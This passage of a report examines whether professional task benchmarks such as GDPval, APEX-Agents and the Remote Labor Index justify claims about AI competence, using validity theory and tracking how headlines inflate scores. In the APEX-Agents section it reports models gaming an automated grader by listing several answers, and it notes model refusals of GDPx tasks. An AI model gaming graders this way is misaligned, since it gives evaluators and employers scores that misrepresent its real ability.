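# Can task-level benchmarks support claims that AI performs at the level of a profession?

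## What does it mean to say that an AI performs at the level of a profession?

A professional task benchmark, or task suite, tests an AI model on the kind of work that lawyers, accountants, nurses or engineers do. Unlike in a written exam, the model receives a request, often with files attached, and must produce a deliverable, such as a legal memo, spreadsheet or slide deck, which is then graded. AI developers and testing companies published several large suites in 2025 and 2026, and many people now read the scores as a measure of how close AI has come to performing at the level of these professions.

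Claims about AI's professional performance vary in scope. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) presents a suite of tasks that OpenAI built from the work of 44 occupations, and concludes that the best models are "approaching industry experts in deliverable quality". It notes that the prompts supply the full context for each task, and that the suite excludes work needing "extensive tacit knowledge" or "communication between individuals". *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), published by Mercor, a hiring platform that matches experts with AI work, states in its headline that "AI Now Outperforms Junior Accountants". It adds that the results "do not mean accountants are replaceable", since the tasks tested what AI is best at "rather than the whole job of an accountant".

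The two sentences make different comparisons. OpenAI's researchers compare files with other files, while Mercor's headline compares models with people of a certain rank. The "junior" accountants held licences and averaged about five and a half years of experience. Barton's text is narrower than the headline. It limits the finding to "medium-length, well-defined accounting tasks" and reports that Mercor considered not publishing, for fear of misinterpretation. Whether that fear was reasonable depends on what an accountant's job involves beyond well-defined tasks.

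### Tasks, jobs, occupations and professions

A task is one piece of work with a recognisable result, such as drafting a will or reconciling a bank account. The Maldives Ministry of Finance's national classification, which uses the International Labour Organization's wording, defines a job as the tasks and duties that one person performs or is meant to perform. It defines an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are highly similar. A public defender in Ohio and a tax partner in London therefore hold different jobs in the same occupation.

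A profession is an occupation that admits its members by qualification and holds them to shared standards, often through a licensing body that can also expel them. Law, medicine, nursing and public accounting are professions in this sense, but many occupations are not, and the task suites include both. GDPval's 44 occupations include lawyers, pharmacists and registered nurses, but also concierges, order clerks, and counter and rental clerks. GDPval uses "industry professionals" to mean people experienced in any of these occupations, which is a broader meaning than a lawyer or a nurse might assume.

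Most attempts to connect AI with occupations use O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks in O\*NET, or about twenty tasks per occupation. Each occupation has a code, a short description, a list of job titles and a list of task statements. Many occupations also have survey ratings of each task's relevance, importance and frequency.

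Lawyers have the code 23-1011.00. O\*NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search* describes them as people who represent clients in litigation and other legal proceedings, draw up legal documents, or advise clients on legal transactions. Divorce lawyers, patent lawyers, tax lawyers and trial lawyers all fall under this one heading. The task statements that follow are a mixed lot:

- Some end in a document, and a benchmark can copy them fairly directly: preparing wills, leases and contracts, or writing legal briefs.
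- Some happen between people: negotiating agreements, selecting jurors, questioning witnesses, supervising legal assistants.
- Some consist largely of deciding what ought to happen, such as advising a client whether to bring a lawsuit or defend one.
- One is hardly a piece of work at all. Lawyers "act as agent, trustee, guardian, or executor", which means that they hold a legal office and answer for how they fill it.

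Splitting an occupation into tasks makes it testable. Test makers can take a statement from the list, write a matching assignment, and ask an AI to do it. GDPval's experts classified their requests against O\*NET's statements. But occupations can share tasks. One task on the lawyer's list is searching public and other legal records to write opinions or establish ownership. O\*NET OnLine's *Job Duties Custom List 23-1011.00* matches it with tasks from other occupations, including examining property titles for delinquent taxes and checking land documents before registration. Doing that work well every day does not make a person or a piece of software a lawyer.

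### Five claims of rising strength

Someone who sees a high score on a suite of legal tasks might take any of five claims from it.

1. The AI did well on these tasks. Graders looked at these particular memos and contracts and rated them highly.
2. The AI would do well on similar tasks. Given another lease to draft next week, with equally clear instructions and equally complete files, it would again produce good work.
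3. The AI can do the occupation's tasks in general. Its ability reaches across the O\*NET list, including the parts that nobody put in the test.
4. The AI could hold the job. A firm could give it one lawyer's position, with the clients, colleagues, deadlines and interruptions that come with it, and the work would get done.
5. The AI can be entrusted with the professional's role. Clients and courts could rely on it as they rely on a member of the bar, and there would be a satisfactory answer to the question of who is responsible when it errs.

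The claims are ordered by how much a person must know before asserting them. The order isn't strict logical containment, because a job requires less than the whole occupation in some respects and more in others. A divorce lawyer, for example, can hold a job without being able to draft a patent application. But OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which announced GDPval, acknowledges that most jobs involve more than a written list of tasks. It gives the example of a lawyer who might have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach. A test that begins with the words "write a brief" leaves out that decision. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* points to what happens between tasks: meetings, industry gossip over lunch, and slowly building a client's trust.

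A very strong claim about tasks can still stop short of a claim about jobs. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, makes such a claim about Claude Fable 5.2, a model that Anthropic released in November 2026. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) asks whether the model is "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that a person can do with a computer, and answers "almost". Mollick notes that this standard leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. The scope of the claim is therefore clear, even to readers who find the verdict too generous or too grudging.

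Better deliverables alone do not settle whether an AI can be entrusted with a professional role. Mercor's *AI impact on jobs* reports that leading models can organise symptoms, identify possible diagnoses and write useful clinical notes when the evidence is already in the record, but that they do not examine patients or "take responsibility for clinical decisions and patient outcomes". When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it likewise reported a high score on a health benchmark but cautioned that ChatGPT "does not replace a medical professional".

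### How the wording climbs

Press coverage of GDPval in autumn 2025 moved from the weakest of these claims most of the way to the strongest. OpenAI had written that the best models were "already approaching the quality of work produced by industry experts", which is a claim about deliverables. Gizmodo (2025) stayed close to this, reporting that ChatGPT could do "some work tasks" as well as humans. *OpenAI says GPT-5 stacks up to humans in a wide range of jobs* (Zeff, 2025), in TechCrunch, made the claim about jobs in its headline. Tom's Guide called the 44 occupations the "full list of jobs affected" and said the answer to whether AI would take the reader's job "probably, is yes", though it then qualified this to "some measure of your job".

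No new evidence came in along the way. GPT-5, the model in the TechCrunch headline, had won or tied about 39% of its GDPval comparisons, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), so graders preferred the human's work roughly six times in ten. Seven weeks before that headline, in *OpenAI says latest ChatGPT upgrade is big step forward*, the Guardian said the same model could not yet take over people's jobs because it could not "continuously learn". Scores on separate, fully specified assignments provide almost no evidence about that ability.

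Developers' own wording has also changed. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported wins or ties in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons and called the model its first to perform "at or above a human expert level". In the same sentence, OpenAI described GDPval as measuring "well-specified knowledge work tasks", but people leave out this qualification when they quote the claim. Nine months later, OpenAI told businesses in *GPT‑6 Astra* that their teams could take on "the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". Clients pay professionals in large part for their judgment, which is harder to assess from a graded file than speed or accuracy. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, the launch evidence lacked one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work.

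Some claims name no task. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5 "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic" (Fortune, 2025). Comparing a model to people of a certain rank, such as those with a doctorate, encourages listeners to assume that it can also do everything else those people can do.

A low score on tasks cannot by itself establish that a job is safe from AI, just as a high score cannot establish that an AI could hold the job. An employer may reorganise the work around the parts that AI does well, and models improve quickly. Barton reports that eighteen months before the accounting study, the best models scored below the average accountant on the same tasks. Even so, Built In's *Your Job Is Still Safe From AI Agents* bases its reassurance on low scores on APEX-Agents, a Mercor suite of tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Fortune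 (2026) similarly suggested that research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would reassure workers who feared replacement, because current models met only low standards on specific workplace tasks.

### Who relies on these claims

Employers have the most immediate use for claims that AI performs at the level of a profession. Constellation Research's *OpenAI calls GPT-5.2 its most advanced model for work* points readers to an article on why executives "need to follow" GDPval, and some firms are already changing whom they hire. In an article from the business school UNC Kenan-Flagler (2026), a researcher named Gallemore says, "If I needed 10 or 20 junior accountants before, maybe I just need two". If a firm overrates the AI and keeps too few people, errors will go uncaught. GDPval's estimates of time and money saved leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and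 colleagues acknowledge. Some years later, the firm will also have fewer experienced staff, because beginners learn by doing routine work. Transformer gives the example of junior lawyers, who spend years drafting memos before they argue in a high court. A firm that underrates the AI keeps paying many times the price for work that a model could have done in minutes, and its staff have less time for clients.

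Regulators who misjudge task scores can harm third parties. A licensing board that treats a task score as proof of professional competence may let a system advise patients or litigants without a qualified person overseeing it. A board that dismisses the scores may keep useful help from people who could never afford a professional. Investors can lose money by betting that AI will replace staff when it doesn't, or by passing over a tool that makes existing staff much more productive. The headline of Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) fits the bet on replacement, but OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, tells Axios that the economic value is coming from AI "as a complement to workers".

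Forecasters have to convert benchmark scores into predictions of when AI will automate work. According to a Fortune headline that ran beside Angelo (2026), *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*, Microsoft's AI chief expects AI to automate all white-collar work within 18 months. Barton starts by observing that benchmark scores have soared, yet AI adoption seems to have added little, if anything, to US productivity growth. Any such forecast must explain this gap. The public uses the same evidence to make longer-term decisions, such as which career to train for. A student who gives up accounting because of a headline cannot easily reverse the choice five years later, and neither can one who trains for work that no longer exists.

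Anyone who uses a score on a task suite needs to know what it measures. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support the users' interpretation of what a score measures. A suite of accounting tasks is a valid test of accounting competence to the extent that high scores reflect that competence rather than just narrower skills, such as searching files and following detailed instructions.

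## What must a test show before its score supports a claim about competence?

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity in the 1950s because many of their tests were meant to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Professional competence is a construct in this sense, because people infer it from work they can see, such as an accountant's reports or a nurse's notes.

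An example from Cronbach and Meehl shows how much such an inference can require. Suppose a test's scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for a researcher who only wants to predict sweaty palms. A researcher who says that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. Anxiety becomes the better explanation if the scores also agree with friends' ratings of how tense the students are and are unrelated to the students' career aims.

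Cronbach and Meehl described a shorter way to validate a test, called content validity, for cases where test makers can define a body of content and sample it systematically. They noted that when the test is a sample of the work itself, the behaviour in it "may be an end in itself". A landlord who wants a good lease doesn't need a theory of what goes on inside whoever drafted it. This helps the task suites a good deal, because test makers can support the claim that an AI drafts good leases with a fair sample of leases. But the claim that an AI is a competent lawyer also covers situations that nobody sampled, so it needs the wider kind of evidence that the anxiety test needed.

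### Two ways a score can mislead

Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself. Shepard's *Evaluating test validity* (2016) quotes the shared standards of US testing bodies, which also tie validity to the "proposed uses of tests". GPT-5.2's 70.9% on GDPval may therefore be good evidence that graders liked its files but poor evidence that a firm can do without its analysts.

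Construct underrepresentation is one of the two main threats to validity that Messick named. It means that a test misses important parts of what it is meant to measure. An accounting test with no ambiguous or incomplete records would have this fault if dealing with such records is part of being a competent accountant.

Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the quality the test is meant to measure. It can make a test too hard, as when a history exam written in difficult prose gives poor readers lower scores than their knowledge of history merits. It can also make a test too easy, as in Messick's example of a sight-reading exercise in which the musician already knows the piece. The equivalent for a language model is contamination, where the test questions, or close variants of them, were in its training data.

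Messick thought that realistic simulations needed particular care because the clues in a rich setting help people manage its complexity. Professional task suites are simulations of this kind. If a folder holds exactly the five files that a task requires, a model can use all five without checking whether each one matters or whether any are missing, but office staff have to check.

What counts as irrelevant depends on the claim. Messick observed that skill in explaining mathematics might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge but belong in a test of broader mathematical ability. Similarly, attractive slides are part of what a consultant delivers, but they should not raise a score for knowledge of tax law.

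### From one memo to a decision

The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned these ideas into a procedure, most fully in a 2013 paper. Kane argued that anyone who relies on a test score should write down each inference between the performance and the conclusion, then look for evidence on each. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) applies this framework to professional exams. The validity argument consists of four inferences, all of which must hold: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and a final decision.

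In an invented task for an accountant, a small charity has received $200,000 and a letter from the donor saying the money is for a new roof on the youth centre. The model gets the letter and the charity's draft accounts, and has to write a one-page memo telling the trustees how to record the gift and how much money they are free to spend. Graders give the memo nine out of ten.

**Scoring** is the step from the memo to the nine points. The graders should agree with one another, and their rubric should reward what matters. If the rubric gives one point for each of ten features, and treating the gift as restricted is only one of them, a memo that lets the trustees spend the roof money on salaries could still score nine.

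Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, read the test code for all 25 public integration tasks in APEX-SWE, a suite of software engineering work. In 13 of them, a deliverable could alter established content from the source data and still pass every test. One task is to upload a file of user records. Its six automated tests check such things as whether the script runs and whether a non-empty file arrives in the right place, but none compares the records with the originals. Three altered scripts passed all six tests, then failed when one check was added. Hua and colleagues call this an evaluation gap because the task itself requires the correct records. They distinguish it from a limit of scope, such as the absence of final sign-off from a GDPval task on grant management, which does not weaken the narrower claim that GDPval was built to support.

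**Generalization** extends the result from this memo to others like it, such as one about a gift of shares or a donor who attached three conditions, and to other pairs of graders. The evidence comes from many tasks, with an estimate of the error in their average score. The tasks need to be spread across the field according to a plan, because a hundred excellent memos about donations would be little evidence that a model can handle payroll. Each task also needs repeated runs, since the same model can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time.

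**Extrapolation** is the inference from performance on the test to performance in a real charity. The test puts the donor's letter in the folder, but in a real charity it may be in a former trustee's inbox, and the treasurer may recall the donor saying on the phone that the roof was only a suggestion. An accountant has to know that there might be a letter, and ask about it. Testing the model on more memos of the same kind cannot show whether it would do that. The evidence has to come from practice. For example, the model could draft memos for real charities under an accountant's supervision, while researchers count how many the auditors later correct.

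The last inference is the **decision**. The same nine points need different supporting evidence depending on what the trustees want to do. If they want their accountant to use the memo as a first draft, they need to know roughly how often such memos are wrong and whether the accountant would notice. If they want to end the accountant's contract, they need to know what harm an uncaught error would do, who would deal with the donor, and what happens when the charity faces a problem that no one has described in a prompt.

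The claim that an AI did well on a test's tasks needs only the scoring inference. The claim that it would do well on similar tasks also needs generalization, and claims about a job, a professional role or a whole occupation need extrapolation as well. Margolis and colleagues consider scoring and generalization well understood by professional exam makers, and extrapolation much harder to support. AI evaluators should expect the same difficulty, and it should increase as their claims broaden.

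### How tests of people earn their conclusions

Makers of professional exams begin with job analysis. They find out, often by surveying people in the job, what those people do and which parts matter most. Without this, test makers can't say what their tasks are a sample of. O\*NET does something similar for the whole US economy.

US rules on hiring tests treat validity as a condition of using a test fairly. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026, set out several ways to justify a test. Employers can rely on content validity to the extent that the test is "a representative sample of the content of the job", but not if the test claims to measure broad traits such as intelligence, common sense or judgment. Those tests need other evidence, such as a study showing that scores correlate with job performance, or a case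 for construct validity. Construct validity requires a job analysis that identifies the important work behaviours and the constructs believed to underlie them (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). The Guidelines don't govern AI benchmarks, but a developer who infers "judgment" from a set of well-made files is making the kind of inference an employer couldn't defend on content validity alone.

Licensing bodies rarely rely on a test alone. According to Margolis and colleagues, a licence usually requires education, supervised experience and one or more exams. By the time a doctor sits a final exam, teachers and senior doctors have watched that person work for years. The exam adds independent evidence about knowledge and clinical judgment. It doesn't have to show by itself that the candidate turns up on time, listens to patients and asks for help.

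The ideal study of whether exam scores reflect competence in practice would show that people who pass perform competently and people who fail don't. Nobody can run that study for a licensing exam, because those who fail never get to practise. Specialty certification is easier to study, since US doctors can generally practise without it. Margolis and colleagues report that certified internists were five times less likely to face disciplinary action than uncertified ones. Heart attack patients whose internist or cardiologist was certified had 19% lower mortality. Internists who scored in the top quarter of their exam had 17% higher odds than those in the bottom quarter of giving diabetes care that followed the guidelines.

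These results make it hard to argue that the exams are irrelevant to practice. But they are mostly correlations, and doctors who seek certification may be more careful in other ways. Two of the three authors also work for organisations that run medical exams. Kane gave such correlations little weight because the outcome measure then needs its own validity argument. For example, a doctor may have a clean disciplinary record because they are good at the job or because they work where few people complain.

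Hiring research offers a closer parallel to the task suites, because many employers use work-sample tests, in which applicants do a piece of the job. In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised 85 years of studies and put the correlation between work-sample scores and later job performance at 0.54, the highest of any single method they compared. Paul Sackett and colleagues revised the estimates in 2022 and put work samples at 0.33. They drew on newer data and argued that earlier researchers had often overcorrected for the fact that studies can only follow the applicants who get hired.

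A correlation of 0.54 means that test scores account for about 29% of the variation in measured job performance, and a correlation of 0.33 means they account for about 11%. Correlations of this size are useful to an employer choosing between applicants, particularly as the measures of performance, usually supervisors' ratings, are themselves rough. But they are modest given that the test copies the job and the test-takers are human, like the people who do the job. No comparable figure exists for AI models.

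### When the test taker is a model

All of this evidence comes from people, and a correlation found in one population may not hold in another. For example, shoe size predicts reading ability among schoolchildren, because both increase with age, but hardly predicts it among adults.

People who have the skills an exam covers tend to have others that it leaves out. Margolis and colleagues concede that medical exams mostly omit professionalism, communication and the ability to work within a system, so someone could score well and practise badly. In the studies they review, this seems to be the exception. Examiners can therefore concentrate on what varies most among their candidates, such as knowledge of the law, and take many other abilities for granted, such as remembering what a client said two days earlier.

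The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument about the bar exam in March 2023, after OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, they pointed out that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. Professional exams put too much weight on subject knowledge and too little on practical skills, which are harder to test in a standard way. Language models are best at recalling and applying subject knowledge, so the exam's narrow focus, though tolerable in a test of people, makes models in particular look more competent than they are.

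Exams for people also have design features that make sense only for people. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that reuses the questions cannot show how a model would cope with awkward numbers. Examiners also don't usually ask the same question in five different wordings, because there is little reason to with people, but small changes in a prompt can change a model's answer.

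The bar exam argument only partly applies to the task suites of 2025 and 2026, which test work that clients pay for, such as contracts and financial models, rather than exam answers. A good contract is useful whether a person or an AI wrote it. But the argument still applies to any ability that writing the contract doesn't test.

Even if the abilities of models turn out to cluster too, that wouldn't be enough to support a claim about competence. Models that do well on one benchmark often do well on others, and Bean and colleagues note that researchers are using factor analysis to look for a few broad capabilities behind many scores. Suppose that, across twenty models, those that write better legal memos are also better at interviewing clients. We could use the memo scores to pick a model for the interview, but we still wouldn't know whether the best of the twenty interviews clients well enough.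 With human candidates, we can judge this from long experience of lawyers who passed the same exam.

The same problem weakens conclusions from failure. A person who can't total a column of figures probably can't value a company, so examiners can use simple tasks to rule people out. But a model may fail at a simple task and succeed at one that most professionals find hard, so a low score on one kind of task is weak evidence about the others.

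### Aren't human licensing tests narrow too?

Defenders of the benchmarks reasonably reply that human professionals also qualify through narrow tests. The bar exam doesn't have to reproduce a lawyer's working week, so they argue that a test for AI shouldn't have to either.

The premise is largely true, more so in law than in medicine. Most US states let a new lawyer take clients after a law degree, a bar exam and a character review, with no period of supervised practice. If society accepts that much extrapolation from exams and coursework, it can't reasonably insist on certainty about a model.

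The reply leaves out the other evidence that surrounds a human's exam score. Even a new lawyer has spent three years with teachers who could fail a student, and belongs to a population with a long record of practising law, both well and badly. A model has its scores and may also have a record of use. That record should count, but developers replace their models every few months, and one version's record is uncertain evidence about the next. Licensing also determines who is accountable for the work, which is a separate matter from competence.

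Researchers still need to justify extrapolating from an AI's test score to its competence, even though human tests are also narrow. The limits of human tests suggest how to do this, and researchers have an advantage over licensing boards. They can give low-scoring and high-scoring models the same supervised work, with a professional catching errors before they reach anyone, and see whether the scores predict the results. This is close to the ideal study, which no licensing board can run. Researchers can also test the same model on a thousand cases in an afternoon, far more than a human candidate could complete.

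### What 445 benchmarks reported

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark authors supply evidence of this kind. They took 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and searched the titles and abstracts for benchmarks of language models, which left 2,189. An AI model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. For each paper, they recorded what the authors set out to measure, which tasks they chose, how they scored the answers and what they concluded.

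| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| The authors define what they are measuring | 78.2% |
| The benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| The authors took tasks from whatever data was readily available | 12.3% entirely, another 27.0% in part |
| The authors report uncertainty or a statistical test when comparing results | 16.0% |
| The authors compare scores with a human baseline | 32.4% |
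| The authors compare the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| The authors offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

The definitions were often shaky, because 47.8% of them were for contested ideas such as harmlessness. The 16.0% figure matters for generalization because a reader who doesn't know the margin of error can't tell whether one model beat another by chance. The margin of error matters more as the top scores get closer together. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation, meaning that they no longer separated the leading models well.

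In the review, 31.2% of papers included a comparison with a more realistic setting. This may be the most telling figure for claims about professions, because such a comparison is the nearest thing in the review to evidence for extrapolation. Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to show what follows from such gaps. They judge it a generally valid test of school mathematics, although contamination has probably inflated its scores over time. They are less comfortable with treating the scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

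The review has its own weaknesses. One reviewer coded most of the papers, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 that two people coded (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The search of conference proceedings also misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review, a limitation noted in the paper. Many of the professional suites come from companies, and GDPval appeared after the review's period had ended, so the review's percentages can't be assumed to apply to them. GDPval does better than most of the 445 on some points, since it uses realistic deliverables and compares them with work by experienced professionals.

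## How are the professional task suites built, and what do they report?

GDPval is one of several suites built with working professionals since 2025, and the suites' makers disagree about most design choices. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data, built the Remote Labor Index from freelance projects. Mercor makes APEX-Agents. A team led from the University of California, Berkeley, makes Agents' Last Exam, and the research firm SemiAnalysis launched GDPx in November 2026. In all of them, the model works as an agent, meaning it can open files, run programs and take many steps before submitting a result.

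Brand and Burnham (2026) compared GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for the research group Epoch AI. The table uses their figures for how long the tasks take people.

| Suite | Tasks | What the AI receives | Average human time | Grading | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 from 44 occupations, 220 of them public | A request, any files it needs, web access | 7 hours | Experts compare the result with a professional's | 84.9% wins or ties (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
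| Remote Labor Index | 240 past freelance projects, 10 of them public | The client's brief and files, web access | 29 hours | People judge whether the result is at least as good as the paid professional's | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 in banking, consulting and law; 240 since September 2026 | A request and a simulated workplace of about 166 files, no web access | 2 hours | An automated grader applies a rubric, and every criterion must pass | 82.4% (Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026) |
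| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 from 55 fields, 122 of them in the current public set | A request, files and a computer with professional software | Hours to weeks | Mostly scripts, which check the result against a hidden reference | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon, autumn 2026) |
| GDPx | 206 in 11 fields | — | — | All-or-nothing in law and finance | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

### Where the tasks come from

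Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and selected the computer-based occupations within them that earn the most in total. They hired people from those occupations to write about 30 tasks for each occupation. Recruits needed at least four years' experience, and the average was fourteen. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task then went through at least three human reviews.

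The Remote Labor Index is made up of projects that freelancers on Upwork had already completed for clients. The freelancers sold the client's brief, the input files and the finished work for an average of $41 per project. The clients had originally paid about $600. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work, worth over $140,000. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut, plus realistic images of it in rose and yellow gold. The makers accepted only projects that a person could judge by looking or listening, so the index includes many 3D modeling, animation, design and audio projects.

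To build *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), Mercor had teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers take roles such as partner or analyst and spend five to ten days on a project for a client played by another expert. The projects produced emails, spreadsheets and drafts, and experts then wrote tasks that someone could do using only those files. Only 58 of the 480 tasks ask for a file, and most ask for a short message. One, for example, asks for a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, which requires finding the share price in a valuation model and the earnings in the annual accounts.

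For Agents' Last Exam, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked experts to upload finished projects that had taken them days or weeks. Engineers turn each project into a task, with a virtual computer that has the right software installed and a script that scores the result. Because the script needs something definite to check, Sun and colleagues would turn down "Design an RPG game with monsters" but accept a request to reproduce a particular existing game, whose map and characters a script can compare with the original's. This requirement makes grading easy and consistent, but it excludes the part of a game designer's work that involves deciding what the game should be.

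Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields that can afford the most capable models, so their SemiAnalysis benchmark does not sample the whole economy. They left out government, real estate and insurance, and 14 specialist data companies helped them make tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance and law. GDPx therefore tests the hardest work they could find in those fields, and a low score is weak evidence of how a model would do with an ordinary week's work in any of them.

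### One GDPval task, from request to grade

Brand and Burnham summarise a public GDPval task in which the AI plays an account manager at a company that makes medical equipment. A prospective client has asked for a quote.

An expert who has done this kind of work writes the request, attaches the client's enquiry and a spreadsheet of prices, and asks for a quote as an Excel file. The quote has to meet certain World Health Organization standards, which aren't in the folder and which the AI is supposed to find on the web. The expert also produces a quote, which becomes the human deliverable, and records which of the occupation's O\*NET tasks the request belongs to. Reviewers comment, and the expert revises.

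The model then gets the request and the files. It has one attempt and can't ask the client what they meant. In the original study, OpenAI ran each model three times on every public task, so each model would have produced three quotes.

Next, a different expert from the same occupation opens the request, the attachments and two unlabelled Excel files, one from the AI and one from the human. The grader picks the better file or calls a tie, and writes down why. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Three graders looked at each AI deliverable, so each model received nine verdicts on this task.

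A win-or-tie rate counts ties in the AI's favour, so it can exceed 50% even when graders prefer the human's work more often. A model with three wins, two ties and four losses, for example, has a rate of 56%. If graders call a share *t* of comparisons ties, two equally good workers would each have a win-or-tie rate of (1 + *t*)/2, not 50%. In the results that Brand and Burnham report, GPT-5.2 tied 21% of the time, so a rate of about 60% would indicate equal quality. Its rate was 71%, comfortably above that. A rate below 50% always means that graders preferred the human's work more often.

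### How the scores have moved

When OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, at 47.6%. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December, and a more expensive version, GPT-5.2 Pro, had reached 74% by February 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, below the standard version, so differences of two or three points at this level probably don't mean much.

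Kan and colleagues say that GDPval and its offshoots are still the general-purpose benchmarks that developers report most often at major launches. One offshoot, GDPval-AA from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses an AI judge to compare models. It includes no human deliverables, so it can rank models but can't show how any of them compares with a professional.

Mercor has tested models on the public GDPval tasks and on an extended set of its own. Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the public tasks and 62.9% on the extended set, and xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 86.0% and 61.8%. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest public score of the five models listed, 78.6%, but the highest score on the extended set, 65.3%. Harder tasks could explain a general drop in scores, but they less easily explain this change in ranking. Contamination, deliberate or not, may have inflated some models' public scores. Mercor sells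 tasks to AI developers and so benefits if people think the public ones are no longer useful, but the change in ranking is a good reason not to rely on the public set alone.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index started much lower. When it launched in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, meaning that evaluators judged its work at least as good as the professional's on six of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects. The Center displayed three of Fable 5's deliverables and judged that a client would not accept any of them. One was a ring that was much better than those of earlier models, but its prongs still looked like low-effort work.

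The top score on APEX-Agents rose from 24.0% in January 2026, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to 30% in February, with Opus 4.6. In September, Fable 5.1 led with 68.6%, and Mercor's *APEX newsletter* now lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% (±4.3 points). But Mercor changed the test in between. In July it found that models were gaining points by offering several answers to questions that had only one, because the automated grader only checked whether the right answer appeared somewhere in the response. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call this "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. Their new grader gives such answers no credit, which lowered some older models' scores by more than 20 points. They also cut the suite to 240 tasks and added missing information to the files, and they report that the clearer tasks raised scores overall. The rise from 30% to 82.4% therefore can't be attributed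 to improvement in the models alone.

Agents' Last Exam has changed too. In June 2026 the best result was 24.0%, from GPT-5.5. Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard for the first version, *Agents' Last Exam*, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 34.2%. For the revised set of 122 tasks, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists the same models at 43.4% and 42.6%, behind Gemini 4 Carbon at 45.9%. With partial credit, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 77.4%.

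Scores on GDPx have risen fastest relative to the benchmark's age. When it launched on 1 November 2026, Opus 5.5 led with 12%, and almost every model scored exactly zero in finance and law. On 26 November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2. Some of the remaining failures are refusals, because safety filters stop certain models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. A firm that needs a cybersecurity specialist should count a refusal as a failure, but a forecaster interested in the model's capabilities shouldn't.

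Scores have risen on all five suites, even though the suites have different tasks, graders and makers. This is good evidence that models are getting better at professional tasks. The size of the improvement is much harder to measure, because two of the suites changed over the same period as the models.

### Why did three suites give 74%, 30% and 4% in the same month?

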